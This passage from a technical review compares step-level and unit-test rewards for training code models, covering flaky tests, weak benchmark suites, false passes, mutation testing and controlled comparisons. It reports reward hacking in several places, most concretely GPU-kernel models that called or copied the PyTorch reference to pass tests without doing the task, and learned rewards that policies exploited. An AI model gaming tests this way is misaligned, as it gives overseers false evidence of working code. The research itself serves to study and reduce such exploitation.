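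Without the test [5,3,4], the faulty program earns the full outcome reward, and step labels don't reveal the bug either. Every prefix gets a positive completion label, because the rest of the program is a passing continuation. The fixed-remainder rule also accepts line 3, since putting `xs[0]` into the corrected program no longer makes any test fail. EGCA needs a failing test to start, so it never compares traces. FunPRM's label correction treats the results of finished programs as correct, so it would preserve the error.

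### From test errors to label errors

Dai and colleagues' rule gives a prefix a positive label if any of up to 20 continuations passes. Suppose no continuation of a prefix can be correct, but 5% of the sampled ones are wrong programs that pass anyway. The chance that at least one of 20 passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Sampling more continuations makes this error more likely, and with 100 its chance is above 99%. To keep it below 5% with 20 continuations, each continuation's chance of passing falsely would have to be below about 0.26%.

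Flaky failures distort outcome rewards more than they distort step labels that accept a prefix if any of its continuations passes. Suppose a suite has 100 tests, and a correct program passes each one 99% of the time. If the tests fail independently, a correct program passes all of them in a single run with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an outcome reward would treat most correct programs as failures. But if a prefix has 20 correct continuations, at least one of them is almost certain to pass. The drawback of accepting any pass is that a single false pass is enough to mislabel a bad prefix as good.

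A stricter threshold changes the balance. The last column describes a sound prefix that the policy completes correctly only 10% of the time, with reliable tests grading the completions.

| Passes required out of 20 | Doomed prefix labelled good | Sound prefix labelled bad because of flaky tests | Sound but hard prefix labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.01% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 3% | 87% |

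Requiring four passes nearly removes both kinds of test error in this example, but it rejects most of the hard prefixes. Using the share of passes as the label avoids the need for a threshold. The doomed prefix would then average 0.05 and the sound one 0.37, which ranks them correctly, though 0.37 is much too low for a sound prefix.

These figures assume that every doomed prefix has the same 5% rate of false passes, but in practice the rate probably varies a lot. After the faulty line 3, it is close to 100% if the tests omit [5,3,4], because the most natural continuation is then a false pass. If one doomed prefix in 20 always led to a false pass and the other 19 never did, the average rate would still be 5%, but only 5% of doomed prefixes would get the wrong label. The largest share that could get the wrong label at an average rate of 5% is 64%.

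Flaky tests may not fail independently. If a network outage makes all 100 tests fail together 1% of the time, a correct program passes 99% of its runs, rather than the 37% expected if each test failed independently at that rate. But if the outage lasts for the whole labelling session, all 20 continuations fail and the any-pass rule gives no protection. A test that rejects every correct program has the same effect in every session, and the search then places the first failure at line 1.

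### One flaky test in a repository

SWE-MILE rewards an agent's edit for the change it makes in the test results. Suppose 100 pass-to-pass tests all pass at the start, and one of them is flaky. It fails after a harmless second edit and passes again after a harmless third:

| Edit | Flaky test | Change in the weighted test score |
|---|---|---|
| First | Passes | 0 |
| Second | Fails | −0.021 |
| Third | Passes | +0.021 |

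For comparison, fixing every target test gives a reward of 0.2. The two errors cancel over the attempt, so the total reward is right, but both edits get the wrong credit. If the failure comes in the last test run, no later run offsets the penalty, and the outcome reward is wrong as well.

SWE-MILE's fixed deduction for breaking anything makes this problem worse, because the penalty for one flaky failure is 70% of the penalty for breaking ten tests. A flaky failure also becomes more likely with more test runs. If the test fails 1% of the time, independently in each run, it fails at least once in 4% of attempts with four runs, the average for fixing bugs. With the 27 runs of a whole-repository task, that rises to 24%.

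### Audits of test quality

Concern about weak tests predates most of the methods in this field. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) described EvalPlus, which extended HumanEval with new test inputs, some written by a language model and others made by altering existing inputs. The new tests exposed many wrong programs that had passed the originals. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the 80-fold expansion lowered pass@k by up to 28.9%. EvalPlus also found errors in 11% of the benchmark's reference solutions.

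Repository benchmarks have similar gaps in their tests. For *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote extra tests for SWE-bench, and people reviewed every case where a passing patch and the reference fix gave different results. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values, but its test only covered the case where both input lists had them. A patch passed even though it raised an error when only one list had missing values.

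The code that reads the test logs was faulty too. It misread test names in 54% of the Verified tasks. In one case, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test. After fixing the code, Yu and colleagues found another 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

Errors of this kind also occur in training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 passing attempts from SWE-smith, a dataset used to train coding agents. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. Most of these differences were harmless or unclear, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong fixes. For R2E-Gym's training data, the figure was 5.4%. No person checked the verdicts, and the SWE-smith estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the review.

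On hard tasks, tests that reject correct work may be the larger problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require unstated implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 18.8% |
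| Other serious flaws | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Another task described one of three problems that the original developers had fixed together, but its tests covered all three. The sample consisted of difficult tasks, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

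These are also the kind of hard tasks where step rewards should be most useful. If the tests reject every natural solution, completion labels will mark good prefixes as failures from the first line.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review found 200 broken tasks among 731, while engineers found 249. The maintainers repaired or retired 480 tasks in their second version. This work took 404 engineer-hours, according to Rajan.

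Training environments need similar maintenance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run. In the open datasets it used, some R2E-Gym tasks had empty descriptions, and 982 TMax-15K tasks lacked the reference programs they needed.

### How often results change

Estimates of flakiness depend on what researchers count and how many times they run the tests. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites a range of 2% to 16% for large software projects, but this is the share of test failures that are flaky, not the share of tests. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes an earlier project that ran each test suite 10,000 times to find tests whose results changed.

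Whether repeated runs reveal a flaky test can depend on the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky. On the new hardware, only 62 gave varying results, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs.

Tests written by agents may be less stable than those written by people. A static check in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) flagged possible flakiness at a rate of 0.435 in agents' tests and 0.301 in people's. The agents' tests more often used random values or accessed files. These flags are only warnings, so many of the flagged tests may be stable in practice.

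*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about coding agents. The researchers reran 1,929 archived evaluations of patches for SWE-bench Verified, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two evaluations, both on the same task, gave varying results.

Another 23 evaluations (1.19%) consistently disagreed with the archived result:

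- Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests.
- Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated machines could not reach.
- Seven had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine.

Rebuilding the software images changed 16 results (0.83%). In this sample, changes to the test list, network or machine affected results much more than variation between identical runs. The sample covers only three repositories from a carefully selected benchmark, so raw training environments are probably less stable.

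An environment can also accept the reference patch but reject other correct patches. Ding and colleagues chose 11 tasks whose reference patches changed a software dependency, then graded patches offline with only the reference's dependencies available. The reference patch passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed. All six passed once the team supplied those patches' own dependencies, so checking an environment with the reference patch alone is not enough. The team chose tasks likely to cause this problem, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

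Execution traces are harder to reproduce than verdicts because every recorded value has to match. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) had a language model rewrite source files into deterministic programs that print their intermediate states. They ran each file three times with the same random seeds and removed the files whose traces were empty or inconsistent, about 75% of the total. This left 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces.

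The 75% is not a flakiness rate, because a program that crashes before printing anything also leaves an empty trace. Three runs can miss rare variation. If a program prints a different trace in one run out of ten, all three runs agree 73% of the time.

### What noisy rewards do to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise the quality of a pass-or-fail reward by

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate.

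Their theory of GRPO predicts that a model improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. They confirmed the pattern by randomly flipping test results while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python.

In the earlier example, with 5% false passes and 63% false failures, a single test run has a J of 0.32. Accepting any pass among 20 continuations raises J only to 0.36, because it nearly eliminates false failures but increases false passes by almost as much. Requiring at least four passes raises J to 0.95, as long as the policy can reliably complete sound prefixes.

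False passes may also do more harm than false failures at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, the models of Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without noise. The difference was smaller in a similar experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where the best average test reward was 0.896 with 50% false failures and 5% false passes, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. That paper cautions against generalizing from this gap because nearly every setting was run only once.

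Real test errors are less random than these flips. A weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so more samples don't average the error out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training. Two groups of models trained on the same 250 tasks and differed only in the tests used. One group used the original MBPP tests, about three per task, and the other used EvalPlus's extra tests, about 105 per task.

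The weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on the weak tests were only 0.20 points worse on new problems. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the Qwen training runs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share didn't grow over 400 training steps.

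This is reassuring for small models trained briefly with outcome rewards, but it may not hold for completion labels, where a few false passes can change the label of a whole prefix. Models can also learn to exploit weak tests, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger are more damaging than random ones.

### Adding and checking tests

The obvious remedy for a sparse test suite is to add tests, as the PRLCoder team did before labelling lines. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task generating tests for SWE-bench, not including the cost of running and reviewing them.

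Generated tests can be wrong. If each test has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a suite of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong test, in which case a binary reward rejects every correct program. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* by choosing the candidate that passes the most tests, so a correct program loses one vote for each wrong test.

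They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the tests. The table shows how choosing among candidates this way changed the percentage of problems solved.

| Code-writing model | HumanEval+: before | After | LiveCodeBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 72.0 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0 | 86.4 | 34.8 | 39.2 |

Ma and colleagues used the tests only to select finished programs, so the gains don't show how well the same tests would work as training rewards.

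Running each new test on the reference solution catches many mistakes with little effort. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak suites failed on the reference fix. An automated process that included this check produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data. But a test that requires `get_annotation` passes on the reference, so tests also need checking against other correct solutions.

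A trainer can also focus on the weakest test suites. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and measured how often the original tests accepted a program that the extra tests rejected. This rate predicted well which tasks would later reward such programs. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false passes.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a suite can detect small bugs. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on them. These copies are called mutants, and the mutation score is

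mutants that fail at least one test / all mutants.

Putting the original bug back into the corrected `second_largest` creates one such mutant, and only [5,3,4] catches it. But a perfect score may be impossible. For example, changing `>` to `>=` in line 5 makes no difference on distinct integers, so no valid test can reject that mutant.

*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) used the mutation score as a reward for writing tests. It gave each test extra credit for the mutants it was the first to catch, thereby assigning credit to steps within a test suite. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method caught 31.3% with 4.7. About half of the mutants still survived, so a trainer could not treat such a suite as complete.

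### Repeated runs and corrected rewards

Rerunning failed tests works well against independent flaky failures. In the example with 100 tests, suppose a test counts as failed only if it fails twice in a row. Each test then wrongly fails a correct program 0.01% of the time, and the program's chance of passing the whole suite rises from 37% to 99%. Reruns don't help with missing tests, wrong tests or a lasting change in the environment.

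Training can also correct for known error rates. If the false-pass rate is f, an unbiased estimate of the true reward is

(observed reward − f) / J.

With the earlier rates of 5% and 63%, the corrected reward is about 3.0 for a pass and about −0.16 for a failure, so it averages 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. With GRPO, the correction has to come after rewards are normalised within the group, because normalisation would cancel a correction made before it.

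Correcting for reward errors has produced small gains on code. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated a learned reward model's error rates from a small set of labelled examples. Correcting for those errors raised accuracy on APPS from 9.01% to 10.50% for one policy and from 8.55% to 8.68% for another. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such corrections assume independent errors and accurate estimates of their rates. Weak test suites break the first assumption because they accept particular wrong programs on particular tasks, so a single average error rate is wrong for most tasks.

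### Judging tests without running them

Mutation testing requires many test runs, which makes it slow to use as a reward. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from the source code and tests whether the test suite will run successfully with a new test, whether that test will cover more lines, and whether it will catch more mutants. One version processed the whole dataset in under three hours, while building the projects and running everything took several days.

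The best model had an average F1 of 0.69 on its validation data. On a separate set of projects, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, depending on the programming language and the question. Overall, it predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests would be useful, close to the true 36%, but this was because its errors for individual languages largely cancelled out. For Go it predicted 41% when the true figure was 67%, and for Java it predicted 27% when the true figure was 7%.

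Such a model could screen out poor tests before a trainer runs the rest. Bruches and colleagues have not tried it as a reward in reinforcement learning, where its errors would add to those in the tests.

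## Whether step rewards beat unit-test rewards

Step rewards and outcome rewards should be compared on the same tests, because errors in the tests affect both. The result depends on whether the scores are used to train the policy, choose among finished programs, or decide which partial solutions a search should continue. Choosing among finished programs is least likely to exploit a scorer's mistakes, because the policy wrote the programs without adapting to the scorer. During training, the policy adapts to the scorer, including its mistakes.

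Whether step rewards win also depends on the baseline. A binary outcome reward is easiest to beat on hard tasks, where whole groups of attempts fail and it gives no gradient. VeRPO gives partial credit for passed tests, weighted by difficulty. This can rank failed attempts too, so a step reward has less to add. For choosing among finished programs, the natural baseline is an outcome reward model (ORM), since anyone with trusted tests could run them instead of using a learned reward.

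### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of step rewards and unit-test rewards uses the same tests for both. If a team writes extra tests to label steps, the outcome reward should use them too, and they might be more useful there. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the tests used to train Qwen2.5-14B, and the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests.

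The sampling budget should include the samples used to produce labels. Dai and colleagues sampled many continuations to label their programs but gave their unit-test baseline no extra samples. Qian and colleagues ran a baseline with extra sampling, GRPO with large groups.

A comparison of step rewards and unit-test rewards should train both from the same starting model, and that model's size matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learned largely from rule-based rewards for final answers. In the team's early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on a mathematics benchmark, while larger models improved substantially. Most comparisons of step rewards use models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, and outcome rewards may look unusually weak at that size.

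Comparisons should also tune each reward equally. Dai and colleagues' PRM, for example, beat the baseline only after they tuned how they selected its training data. Ouyang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters and hardware for all their rewards, which is stricter than most studies, though the same settings can still suit one reward better than another.

Finally, confirming small differences in scores requires repeated runs. A policy that solves each of 500 tasks with an independent probability of 60% will usually score between 56% and 64%. Retraining the policy adds more variation.

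### ORPS: scoring drafts or lines of reasoning

Yu and colleagues, in *Reasoning Through Execution*, compared two sizes of step directly. Their method, ORPS (Outcome-Refining Process Supervision), is a search that trains nothing. A language model reasons about the task and writes a program. The system runs the program on unit tests and also measures its speed and complexity. The same model then reads the results, writes a critique and gives a score. Each draft's total is

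0.5 × critique score + 0.5 × execution score.

The search keeps the three best drafts, writes 20 new candidates from each, and repeats this for up to five rounds. For example, after `second_largest` fails on [5,3,4], one branch could repair line 3 while another switches to sorting.

The main benchmark was LBPP, a set of 162 competition-style problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a single attempt solved 40.1%, best-of-N sampling 53.1% and ORPS 59.9%, using tests the model wrote itself. ORPS reached 77.8% with the benchmark's own tests, but those tests apparently also grade the answer, so ORPS could keep searching until a solution passed. Without the benchmark's tests, ORPS beat best-of-N in only 6 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in 1 and lost in 8, including all 5 on MBPP.

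Yu and colleagues then changed what the scorer judged and whether it had special training. The figures are percentages of LBPP problems solved.

| Scorer | Judges drafts after running them | Judges lines of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| The untrained model's own judgement | 59.9 | 38.3 |

"Outcome-Refining Process Supervision for Code Generation" (ORPS) concludes that outcome-level signals work better than line-level ones and that code generation doesn't need trained process reward models. But the line-level baseline was weak, since both line-level searches did worse than a single attempt with no search. The line-level scorer also judged lines of reasoning text before any program had run, so the comparison changes the evidence as well as the size of the step. Removing execution results from ORPS lowered its score by 16.1 points to 43.8%, so missing execution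 results could explain most of the 21.6-point gap between the untrained scorers.

Both trained scorers had tiny training sets compared with the one that Dai and colleagues labelled by running continuations. One used 13,644 labels from GPT-4o. The other used 836 steps that three of the researchers had checked by hand, with only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

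In another test, each method had the same number of model calls. REx, an earlier method, repairs programs and chooses which draft to repair next.

| Method | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with GPT-4o labels | 44.4 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| PRM with human-checked labels | 40.7 | 38.3 | 42.0 |
| REx | 43.2 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| ORPS | 48.4 | 55.6 | 64.2 |

More search made the GPT-4o-labelled PRM worse, possibly because a larger pool contains more bad ideas that the scorer overrates. On CodeContests with 100 calls, ORPS solved 20.6% of problems, REx 13.3% and the better PRM 9.9%. The experiments support running code before scoring it. They are weaker evidence against step-level feedback, because the drafts that ORPS scores are intermediate steps of a search.

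### Learned scorers in training

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using PRMs in training. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since model labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. And a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, while retraining it takes more resources and complicates the process. The team found PRMs good at reranking answers and guiding search, but judged the benefit small compared with the extra computation in large-scale training. The paper gives no figures for the attempt, and adds that the failures don't show the approach can't work.

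These reasons apply fully to PRMs that score lines or thoughts, but less to code that a trainer can run. An edit to a repository has a clear boundary, and SWE-MILE grades it with hidden tests instead of a learned model. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained without a PRM, solved 65.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 36.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Training without a PRM can therefore bring large gains, but there is no matching run with a PRM to show what it would have added.

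Other teams have also found learned rewards more reliable for selecting programs than for training models. *ACECODER* (2025) reports consistent gains from its reward models in best-of-N selection, but sometimes worse results when they supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, which the team suggests may be due to reward hacking. *ReCode* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a learned reward for the reasoning behind the code. When the team added this reward to the test reward, the reasoning reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. When only successful programs could earn the reasoning reward, it rose slowly and performance improved steadily. However, this restriction means that the reasoning reward gives no signal on tasks where every attempt fails.

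However, reward hacking isn't inevitable over a training run of ordinary length. In *CodeRM-NT*, Xia, Zhang and Sun (2026) trained a reward model on scores from a tree search guided by a language-model judge. The reward model scores a whole program without running it, so it is an ORM rather than a PRM. The table compares its results as a training reward with those of model-written unit tests, averaged over six benchmarks.

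| Policy | Unit tests | CodeRM-NT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1 | 72.7 |

CodeRM-NT did better than a reward based on synthetic tests on 19 of the 30 individual scores, worse on eight and the same on three, so the two rewards were roughly equal. Xia and colleagues themselves call the synthetic tests unreliable, and trusted tests might have done better. *CodeScaler* (2026), another learned reward for code, improved its base model by 14.64 points without test cases. It also chose among candidates about as well as unit tests did, at a tenth of the latency. Both results weaken the case for step rewards as a substitute for missing tests, because a single learned score per program may be enough.

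It is also unclear how much a PRM for code learns about code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, 2026) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used each to choose among programs that three models wrote for four benchmarks. The mathematics PRM did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. On average, the programs it chose solved 63.6% of problems and those the code PRM chose solved 62.6%, compared with 60.8% for majority voting and 58.8% without selection.

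One explanation is that both subjects share signs of good reasoning, such as rechecking an earlier step. Another is that the code labels contained little information about code, since they came from a language model instead of test runs. Chen and colleagues did not compare against an ORM or unit tests, so the gains don't show that scoring each step was necessary.

### Whether step labels need less data

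Step labels might still let a model learn from fewer attempts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examined this mathematically. They imagine a set of recorded attempts of H steps each. Under process supervision, every step comes with its true reward. Under outcome supervision, each attempt comes only with the total, R. Their method recovers step rewards from the totals by finding the reward function r that minimises

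(r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)², summed over all attempts.

This can work because attempts share steps. If two programs differ only in line 3, any difference between their totals belongs to that line.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's average reward is then at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where n is the number of attempts and N the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a state and takes a certain step there, and how often the recorded attempts do. Learning from outcomes is therefore no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

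The theorem may guarantee little for code. If the state is the whole text so far, the last state and token determine the entire program, so C compares the probabilities of whole programs and can be enormous. Outcome and step labels then have similar guarantees, but both are weak. The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. If a failed attempt fixed one of two target tests, running the tests midway reveals this, but a binary outcome of 0 does not.

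The advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model. For text, the advantage is the change in the chance of success from one prefix to the next, as in potential-based shaping. Rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy. Dai and colleagues' line rewards are closer to rewarding the chance of success, so rewarding the change between lines might have worked better.

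### The controlled comparisons

In each row of the table, one team ran both sides of the comparison from the same starting model. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means the finer-grained signal did better.

| Use | Method | Step unit | Label source | Rival | Model | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dai and colleagues | Line | Completion labels | Binary tests | Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench | +2.6 |
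| Training | PRLCoder | Line | Fixed-remainder labels | ORM | CodeT5+ | MBPP | −1.4 (pass@1), +5.9 (pass@80) |
| Training | Nechnech and colleagues | Function | Function tests | Outcome labels | 1.5B model | LiveCodeBench | Probably under +1 |
| Training | Double rollout | First 90% of reasoning | Completion share | GRPO | Qwen3-30B | LiveCodeBench v5, v6 | +2.4, +1.3 |
| Training | CodeRL | Token | Learned critic | Equal token weights | CodeT5 | APPS | +0.6 |
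| Training | RLTF | Line | Error location | No line penalty | CodeT5 | APPS | +0.04 |
| Training | StepCoder | Lines that ran | Coverage | No masking | DeepSeek-Coder | APPS+ | +2.9 |
| Training | EGCA | First divergence | Compared traces | Evenly spread credit | Policy at 78.6% untrained | HumanEval | +3.1 |
| Training | BoostAPR | Edit | Stack traces | One reward per patch | Same policy, three runs | SWE-bench Verified | +2.4 |
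| Training | ExecVerify | Predicted state | Traces | Output and input questions | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Nine code-writing measures | +2.2 |
| Training | CodeRL+ | Predicted variable | Execution | Test rewards | Qwen 7B | Code-writing average | +2.8 |
| Training | MURPHY | Draft | Tests on revisions | Best alternative | OLMo 2 7B | HumanEval | +6.2 |
| Training | μCode | Draft | Learned verifier | Imitating successful dialogues | 8B model | MBPP, HumanEval | +4.6, −1.9 |
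| Training | Li, Liu and colleagues | Test | Share passed | Binary tests | Three models | LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | −2.2 to +0.3 |
| Training | VeRPO | Test | Weighted share passed | VeRPO without it | Qwen3-8B | CodeElo | +5.8 |
| Training | Graph Credit | Component | Tests and dependencies | Reward without it | Qwen 4B | WEAVE | +1.7 |
| Training | SWE-MILE | Agent action | Hidden tests and files found | No step credit | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | +4.4 |
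| Training | CodeLift | Run of actions | Hidden tests | Final patch only | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | +2.5 |
| Training | DepGPO | Command | File tracing | GRPO | Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +5.6 to +14.1 |
| Training | FLARE | Agent action | Learned judge | Outcome reward | Same starting model | Four agent benchmarks | +3.5 |
| Choosing | Wang, Li and colleagues | Line | Completion share | ORM | PaLM 2-S | MBPP | −2.6 (all lines), +1.0 (last three) |
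| Choosing | FunPRM | Function | Corrected completion labels | ORM | o4-mini | LiveCodeBench | +1.5 |
| Search | ORPS test | Line of reasoning | Model's judgement | Drafts judged after running | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LBPP | −21.6 |
| Search | SWE-TRACE | Agent action | Learned judge | Choosing whole attempts | 30B model | SWE-bench Verified | +1.3 |

Most differences are positive, but in 22 of the 24 rows the team had designed the finer-grained method it was testing. The exceptions are ORPS, whose designers favoured drafts, and the partial-credit study by Li, Liu and colleagues. The results of both mostly favoured the rival method. Teams may also be less likely to publish a step reward that failed.

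Some baselines were also weak, such as GRPO in the DepGPO experiments. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* suggests that PRLCoder's baseline, an outcome reward model (ORM), was biased towards predicting errors and misclassified correct programs. This would explain why training with it reduced the number of problems solved when many attempts were allowed.

Adding a second reward can also lower performance. After Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder on the sum of the format and execution rewards, it scored 47.6% on HumanEval, more than 11 points below its score with either reward alone. These were rewards for whole programs, but adding a step reward to a test reward could have the same effect.

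### The case for each side

Step rewards are meant to help when every attempt in a group fails, because an outcome reward then gives all the attempts the same score. They can help only if some failed attempts contain useful parts, the step signal can identify those parts, and reinforcing them leads to complete solutions. The second condition is most likely to hold when a computer tests the state after each edit, and least likely when a model judges a line.

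The third premise has the least support. It did not hold for partial test credit in the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues' line-level rewards helped little on the hardest problems. SWE-MILE's gains don't settle whether the premise holds, since its bug-fixing runs skipped unanimous groups.

The case for using test rewards alone also assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds, that the tests reject most wrong programs, and that extra attempts use fewer resources than equally useful step labels. All three assumptions are plausible for a strong model on short contest problems. They are less plausible for an agent that takes 100 actions per attempt, because each extra attempt uses a lot of resources and a single result has to serve as feedback on many unrelated decisions. Agents have shown the clearest gains from testing intermediate states.

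### Wrong programs that pass

Dai and colleagues treat their PRM as a training aid and not a safeguard, on the premise that wrong code rarely passes several tests. What matters for training, though, is the share of passing programs that are wrong, and this depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a share c of programs is correct and always passes, and wrong programs pass with probability f, then the share of passing programs that are wrong is

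f(1 − c) / (c + f(1 − c)).

With f = 5%, the results are:

| Correct programs | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

The premise is therefore reasonable for tasks the policy often solves, but it can fail on the hard tasks that motivate dense rewards. Even if the premise holds, completion labels are only a training aid, because they depend on the same tests. A safeguard would need separate evidence, such as function tests, stronger hidden tests or a reviewer.

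Some programs pass the tests without doing the task, as Baronio and colleagues saw when training models to write GPU kernels. Smaller models often called or copied the PyTorch reference implementation they were supposed to replace. A stronger model rewrote the simple operations but left the one worth optimising, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. When every genuine attempt fails, such a program can be the only one to earn a reward, and in a group of eight attempts GRPO would then give it an advantage of +2.65. The team responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

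Several studies, including the audits by Rajan and Zhang, have counted wrong programs that pass their tests. For mathematics, Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning. None of the code studies in the table compares step rewards with test rewards on either measure. *MONA* comes closest. It tested whether judging each step separately reduced the exploitation of easy tests, but it compared this method with an agent graded on tests the agent had written itself.

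A rough version of the measurement would be easy, because HumanEval+ is HumanEval with EvalPlus's extra tests. After Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen on execution, 150 of its programs passed HumanEval, and 10 of those failed the extra tests. After training on static checks, 11 of 140 did. Xia and colleagues' five models averaged about seven programs that failed only the extra tests after training on unit tests, and about eight after training on CodeRM-NT. Dai and colleagues report HumanEval scores but not HumanEval+ scores, so their results don't show whether line rewards changed this number.
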